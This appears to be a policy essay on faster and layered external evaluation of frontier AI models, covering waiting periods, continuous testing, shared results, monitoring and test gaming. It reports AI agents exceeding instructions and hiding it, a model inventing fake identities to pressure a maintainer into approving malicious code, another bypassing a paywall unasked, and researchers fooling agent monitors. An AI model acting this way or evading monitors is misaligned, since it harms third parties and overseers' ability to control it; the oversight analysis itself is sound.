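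Regulators could also slow development by limiting the share of a company's computing power used for AI capabilities research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such limits to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A limit slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. But a limit wouldn't by itself give evaluators any time with a model before the company started using it.

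### Arguments about a fixed wait

A fixed waiting period reduces the pressure to finish testing quickly. If a company can start using a model as soon as its tests are done, each extra day spent reading transcripts delays that use by a day. With a ten-day minimum, evaluators who finish on day six can use the other four days for reruns without delaying the model's use. The pressure returns after day ten, so evaluators who need two weeks would face it for the last four days.

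A fixed date is also easier to enforce than a judgement about whether a model is safe. An auditor only has to check the hash and the date, whereas a safety assessment may lead to a long dispute. Lifland supports letting governments block dangerous models, but thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

Companies may object that they would lose ground to competitors who don't wait. A law that applied to every domestic developer would remove much of this disadvantage, and each company could keep using its older models, but the law wouldn't bind foreign developers. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.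 A two-week wait would put much less of that lead at risk, though it would also gain much less time.

Another objection is that a company could wait without doing any useful testing. Anthropic's 14-day commitment, as Häggström quotes it, restricts how the company uses a model but doesn't specify any tests. annawang's plan does require testing, but a company might satisfy it with a few quick benchmarks. Amodei's proposals for mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies would help, because someone other than the developer could use the waiting period to test the model.

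Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring developers to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Many more people could then find its faults, including ones that a small team of evaluators would not think to look for.

Patel's rule would work badly for a model too dangerous to release, because the public would encounter its abilities before anyone had fully tested them. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model private, but then could never use it to build a successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. Patel's 90 days would not have started during that time.

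A single waiting period will also be wrong for some models. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together, an agent remembers earlier tasks, or a task lasts a long time. A ten-day test is unlikely to find a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for a month. This is one reason to let the period grow.

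Ten days may be more than evaluators need for a minor update. The wait would slow research only a little, since a slightly better model speeds up the work only slightly. Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw could do much more harm, which is why an emergency exception matters.

Regulators could end the wait when a model passes certain tests instead of after a fixed period. This would suit different models better, but it would bring back the pressure to finish testing quickly. Regulators could instead require both a minimum period and a completed evaluation before the developer could use the model.

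Even a simple waiting rule depends on some testing before the wait begins. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and annawang's applies to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If a developer needs a week of tests to learn that a checkpoint qualifies, its staff may use the checkpoint for research during that week. Treating every new checkpoint as covered until tests show otherwise would prevent this, but it would briefly delay many models that turn out to be exempt.

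## Proposals for continuously updated evaluation

A waiting rule that covers only significantly stronger models can't start until someone has tested the model. Evaluators could supply that result sooner if they tested on a regular schedule instead of starting again at each release. Suppose they run a test every I days and each result takes D days. If a model is equally likely to cross a danger threshold at any time between two tests, and the next test catches it, then

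average detection lag = I/2 + D

The longest possible lag is I + D. The 73 days in the table is the gap between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

| Time between tests | Turnaround time | Average detection lag | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 days | 14 days | 50.5 days | 87 days |
| 73 days | 1 day | 37.5 days | 74 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 17.5 days | 21 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 4.5 days | 8 days |

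Weekly tests would cut the average lag from about 50 days to 18 even if each result still took two weeks, although evaluators would always have two tests under way. Cutting the turnaround to one day without testing more often would shorten the lag much less.

### Infrastructure that stays in place

Evaluators can do much of their preparation before a model exists. They can keep a working harness, agree on an interface with the developer, settle the confidentiality terms and arrange computing capacity. Some of the software is already public. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations in the cloud, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it.

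A standing harness could save much of the time spent on set-up, as HAL's common interface did when it cut the set-up for a benchmark from a person-week to hours. But new models will still break existing integrations, as OpenAI's o3 did when it dropped a setting that scaffolds relied on. The harness therefore needs staff who can repair it on the day a checkpoint arrives.

A higher rate limit could save more time than any of this. In the running example, with 10 million tokens per rollout, it cuts the run from 8.3 days to 20 hours. An evaluator who ran one such test a month would need the extra capacity for 240 hours a year, or less than 3% of the time, so the developer wouldn't have to reserve it all year.

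Anthropic has done the most to arrange access in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave the METR employees equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators with permanent access don't have to negotiate for each model or wait for a pre-release checkpoint.

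Evaluators with access to a model still need tests to run on it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even a team working in Anthropic's offices would need months to build a cyber range like Zero Energy.

### Sharing results between evaluators

Some runs are unnecessary because another team has already done them. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run the same benchmark on overlapping sets of models. They can't build on each other's work because most published results are a single accuracy figure, without the scaffold, the prompt or the individual answers. If all four ran PaperBench at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000 in total.

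The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, wants evaluators to publish results in a common format called Every Eval Ever. The project began in February 2026 and accepts results from both developers and outside evaluators, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* lists four blocks of information in each record: who produced the result and how, the model tested, the settings used, and how to interpret the scores. Evaluators can also add the model's individual answers. A tool converts existing results from three common harnesses, including AISI's Inspect, to the format.

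Contributors can leave fields blank, which makes it easier to add old results. But a record might still lack the token budget, which was missing from most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked.

According to Hugging Face's figures, using each expensive test result twice halves the cost, while keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cuts it by 50% to 71%. These figures don't clearly support its claim that using each result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. Reuse loses no accuracy, though, and evaluators can combine it with shorter tests.

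Coverage is another limit. *Evaluation Cards*, a related project that combines results with information about models and benchmarks, contains 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. That is about 18 results per model, and less than 3% of possible model-benchmark pairs. Popular models probably have many more, but an evaluator who needs a particular result will often have to run the test.

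Models' answers to individual questions are more useful than overall scores because other researchers can use them to find faulty questions or design shorter tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing these answers routinely, and its team built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 questions, or about 65 per question. Such records could supply the past results that methods such as tinyBenchmarks need.

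For an unreleased model, however, only the developer has results to share. A regulator could ask for the complete logs on the first day of access. Evaluators could then check token budgets and look for cheating without repeating every run, and they could rerun a random sample to check that the logs were accurate. Full logs would also have made it easier for METR to check the scores Anthropic gave it for Claude Mythos 5.1.

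Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Later models may learn a published task in training, and transcripts of a successful cyberattack or detailed biological advice could be misused. Evaluators could publish the scores, settings and token budgets, but share the tasks and transcripts only with other approved testers. This would save less work, since fewer people could reuse the tasks and transcripts, and governments would have to trust each other with them.

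### Testing during training

Shared results and faster set-up help little if a model is already dangerous before any outsider receives it. Marius Hobbhahn argues that release is no longer the important barrier, which implies that evaluators should start during training. Developers already save checkpoints along the way, so they could run a short test on one each week and a longer test when the score jumps.

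The cost of repeated testing rises quickly if each test is large. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series. Perlitz and colleagues, quoted by Hugging Face, noted that the cost of evaluating checkpoints "may even surpass" that of the initial training. Pythia's models were small, and evaluation would cost less relative to training for a frontier model.

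In the running example, a full test uses 12 billion tokens. Running it weekly for three months would use 156 billion. A screen of 100 rollouts would use 1 billion tokens each time, so 13 weekly screens would use 13 billion, only slightly more than one full test.

Tests during training are more useful as an alarm than as a reason to skip later tests. A high score shows that the model already has the ability being tested, but a low score early in training means little. Developers often teach a model to follow instructions and use tools late in training, and a checkpoint that can't yet operate a command line will fail a cyber test regardless of how much it has learned about hacking.

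Someone other than the developer also has to see the results, or the developer could ignore an inconvenient one. Few outsiders can test a model at this stage, because it normally hasn't left the company. Permanent access such as METR's could allow outside testing if it covers models still in training.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

AISI is developing methods to forecast a model's performance with a large token budget from runs with smaller ones, though it still lists whether this can work as an open question. Its cyber results suggest one approach. If each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, an evaluator can measure the rate at a few small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones.

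Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 26% with 5 million and 32% with 10 million. Its score rises 6 points with each doubling. Since 50 million is about 2.3 doublings above 10 million, the forecast for 50 million tokens is 46%. The evaluator would need at most 12 billion tokens for the 1,200 rollouts instead of 60 billion. At a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take 8.3 days instead of 42.

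A small error in the slope changes the estimate. If the gain above 10 million tokens were 4 points per doubling, the true figure would be 41%. On a benchmark like HealthBench, where models stop improving early, the line would predict gains that don't occur.

The more dangerous error is to underestimate what a model can do with more tokens. Since no model completed *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens, every run at 10 million or less would fail, and a line fitted to those results would predict failure at any budget. A forecast that used partial progress, such as the number of machines an agent had broken into, might do better, but evaluators would still need some long runs to check it.

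Evaluation runs keep getting longer. The latest models AISI tested scored higher when given more than 100 million tokens per task, and one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a program in the MirrorCode benchmark. At 1 million tokens a minute, a 1-billion-token run takes almost 17 hours.

Evaluators can't safely use an older model's results to fill in missing results either. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, despite doing better on average.

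### Assessing a company as a whole

METR has instead tried assessing all of a company's most capable models, and the safeguards around them, at regular intervals. Its first Frontier Risk Report came out on May 19, 2026, after an exercise in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used them.

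METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive and opportunity. It tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. For evidence of motive, it collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this.

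The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or sustain it against a serious effort to shut it down. The agents did well on software projects where progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. They also relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning would probably notice a plan to cause harm.

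A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that the monitors were weak, or that reading the model's reasoning might make up for it.

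This kind of assessment frees evaluators from the release schedule, but it still takes time. At least seven weeks passed between the end of the exercise and publication, and METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Some of the delay may have come from agreeing what to publish; METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared.

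In its second exercise, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at a single company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR published its findings on November 5, a week after the work ended and 85 days after it began.

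*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The team's main measure was Anthropic's own version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

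When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Deep access let METR find something that outsiders could not have found. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

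### Automated test writing and review

Software could speed up the work that still depends on people, especially writing new tasks and reading transcripts. Results so far have been poor for writing tasks, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

Software can check tests that people have written. Hugging Face cites an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, presumably because the correct response to many requests was to leave the booking alone. Running a do-nothing agent takes minutes and would expose this flaw before an evaluator spent days on the full test, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining tasks measure anything important.

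Automated review of transcripts has a better record. HAL's log analysis found that agents broke explicit instructions in their final answers on more than 60% of failed tasks. On two benchmarks, agents made at least one failed attempt to use a tool in almost every run. People could have found this by reading thousands of transcripts, but nobody would have done so for each new model.

It is harder to tell how much an automated reviewer misses. Suppose 20 of the 1,200 rollouts in the running example involve cheating. A reviewing model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3.7% of the honest ones, so staff receive 60 transcripts, 16 of them real cases. The other four are among the 1,140 that the model passed. If staff read 100 of these at random, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each, they have a 31% chance of finding at least one.

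Planting known cases is more efficient. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, agents received a second task alongside an ordinary software task. Another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be doing something else. Because METR knew which agents had a second task, it could measure the reviewer's accuracy directly. It found that accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the reviewer.

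A new frontier model may be stronger than any model available to review it. Evaluators could use the new model to review its transcripts, but it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make or protect itself. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to find scaling laws for monitors, which would describe how accuracy changes as models improve. If these laws held for new models, an evaluator could estimate a reviewer's error rate before the new model arrived.

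Frequent automated tests also need supervision. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during an AISI test and used them to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but running tests weekly with nobody watching would give a model many more chances to cause harm.

### Monitoring models in use

Some behaviour is too rare for tests to find reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a test of 1,200 rollouts has about a 0.1% chance of detecting it, whereas ten million real uses would produce about ten cases. Monitoring real use therefore shortens the time it takes to detect dangers that tests missed, though some harm may have happened by then.

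It can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed the incident and said the model had not accessed individual voters' records.

Faster monitoring would also speed up incident reports, since the EU Code's deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved.

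Outside evaluators can also test the systems that monitor AI agents. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get past the monitor on its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this. Evaluators who find a flaw in a monitor therefore have to return to check the fix, just as they would retest a model.

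Monitoring covers only what the developer can see. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and the developer has no logs to read, so testing before release matters more for these models. Even on a monitored service, criminals may avoid detection by spreading an attack over many accounts or disguising it as ordinary security work.

When monitoring finds something serious, outside evaluators need to follow up quickly. METR has published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved during the hacking of Hugging Face. A regulator could arrange such investigations in advance by agreeing on who would do them and which logs the company would hand over.

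### A layered service for regulators

The scheme in this table is a synthesis of these proposals. No single organisation has put it forward, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Layer | What evaluators do | What triggers it | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen | 100 random tasks and five attempts at a long attack | each week of training, and before any internal use | 1 day |
| Fuller evaluation | the whole task set, larger token budgets, elicitation and human review | a high screen score, any successful long attack, or random selection | 2 to 6 weeks |
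| Company review | study of internal models, monitoring and the pace of research | every six months, or signs that research has sped up sharply | about 3 months |
| Incident test | an attempt to repeat the behaviour and check the fix | a serious incident | a few days |

A one-day screen is feasible only with a fast connection. It needs up to 1.25 billion tokens, at 10 million for each of the 100 tasks and 50 million for each long attempt. At 1 million tokens a minute, this takes 21 hours, which leaves almost no time to fix a fault or read a transcript. At 10 million a minute, processing the tokens takes about two hours, and the run time then depends on the slowest long attempt. An attempt with seven hours of writing would fit within the day, but Zero Energy would not, because GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours.

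The screen's cut-off should be well below the rule's actual threshold. Suppose a rule applies to models that complete at least half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the screen clears only models that score 35% or lower. A model whose true rate is 50% then has about a 0.2% chance of being cleared. The drawback is that a model with a true rate of 40%, which the rule doesn't cover, goes on to the fuller evaluation 82% of the time, though a model at 20% almost never does.

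The five long attempts give much weaker protection. A model that can complete the attack 30% of the time will fail all five attempts in 17% of screens, and one that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all five in 77%. A model that passes should therefore get only provisional clearance, to be reviewed when more results arrive.

If a regulator also randomly picked one in ten of the models that passed its screen and sent them to a fuller evaluation, it would gradually learn how often the screen was wrong, which AISI didn't know about its own first tier. If it tested weekly, it would need to pick from models or major versions rather than from every checkpoint, or it would soon have more full evaluations than it could staff.

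Anthropic's safety policy offers a possible trigger for the company review. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy's threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

METR's results show why a regulator would have to specify how to handle uncertainty. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, doesn't settle whether progress has doubled, and METR's comparison period may not match the one in the policy. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from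 future models. If a rule had started a review whenever the interval included 2, the regulator would not have had to wait for the company's decision.

### Gaming the tests

A test that runs every week gives the developer 13 chances in three months to learn its contents. The developer could then train the model to fail or refuse those tasks without removing the underlying ability. The same thing can happen by accident when staff keep the training methods that produce reassuring scores.

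Choosing which checkpoint to submit can distort the result. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints with the same true success rate of 50% and tests each on 200 tasks. Chance alone will put the lowest score about 6.5 points below the true rate on average. If the developer submitted only that checkpoint, its model would appear safer than it is.

A regulator could prevent this by making the developer register each checkpoint before testing it, as annawang's waiting rule would, and by choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. It could also keep a private set of tasks and tell the developer only whether the model passed. According to Hugging Face, an earlier study by Kapoor and colleagues found that 7 of 17 agent benchmarks had no private tasks, and that 5 of the other 10 held back the wrong kind of task.

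Private tasks also become less useful over time, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them. Evaluators would have to replace some every few months, and models can't yet produce the replacements for them. Secrecy also makes a failed test harder to challenge, since the developer can't see whether the task was broken. An independent reviewer with access to the tasks could settle such disputes.

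A private screening test covers known attacks, so it can still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Running it more often doesn't fix this. Open-ended challenges like METR's and monitoring of real use are more likely to find such dangers, but they take longer and their results are harder to turn into a rule.

### Redactions, staff and legal powers

In the November assessment, METR had deep access but could give the public little evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

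Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An evaluator in a voluntary arrangement can't do much about this. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that team member's work.

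Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. A regulator could read the full version and publish a shorter one, so that someone besides the company and its chosen evaluator would have seen the evidence. The regulator would need security good enough to prevent leaks.

It would also need people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Reviewing four companies twice a year at that rate would take about 220 person-weeks, or the work of roughly five full-time staff. A government could afford that, but only a limited number of people can do the work, and AI companies want to hire them. The screens, fuller evaluations and new tasks would need many more people.

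Public bodies can get help from outside organizations such as METR, which works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access and tokens. If several governments relied on METR, they would avoid duplicating its work, but they would also miss whatever it missed and have to wait when it was busy.

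A regulator's legal powers differ by layer of evaluation. It can screen a public model without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to interview staff or test checkpoints during training. The European Commission can now demand information and access to models. In the United States, the federal scheme is voluntary, so a company could accept the quick screen and refuse the fuller evaluation that a high score is meant to trigger.
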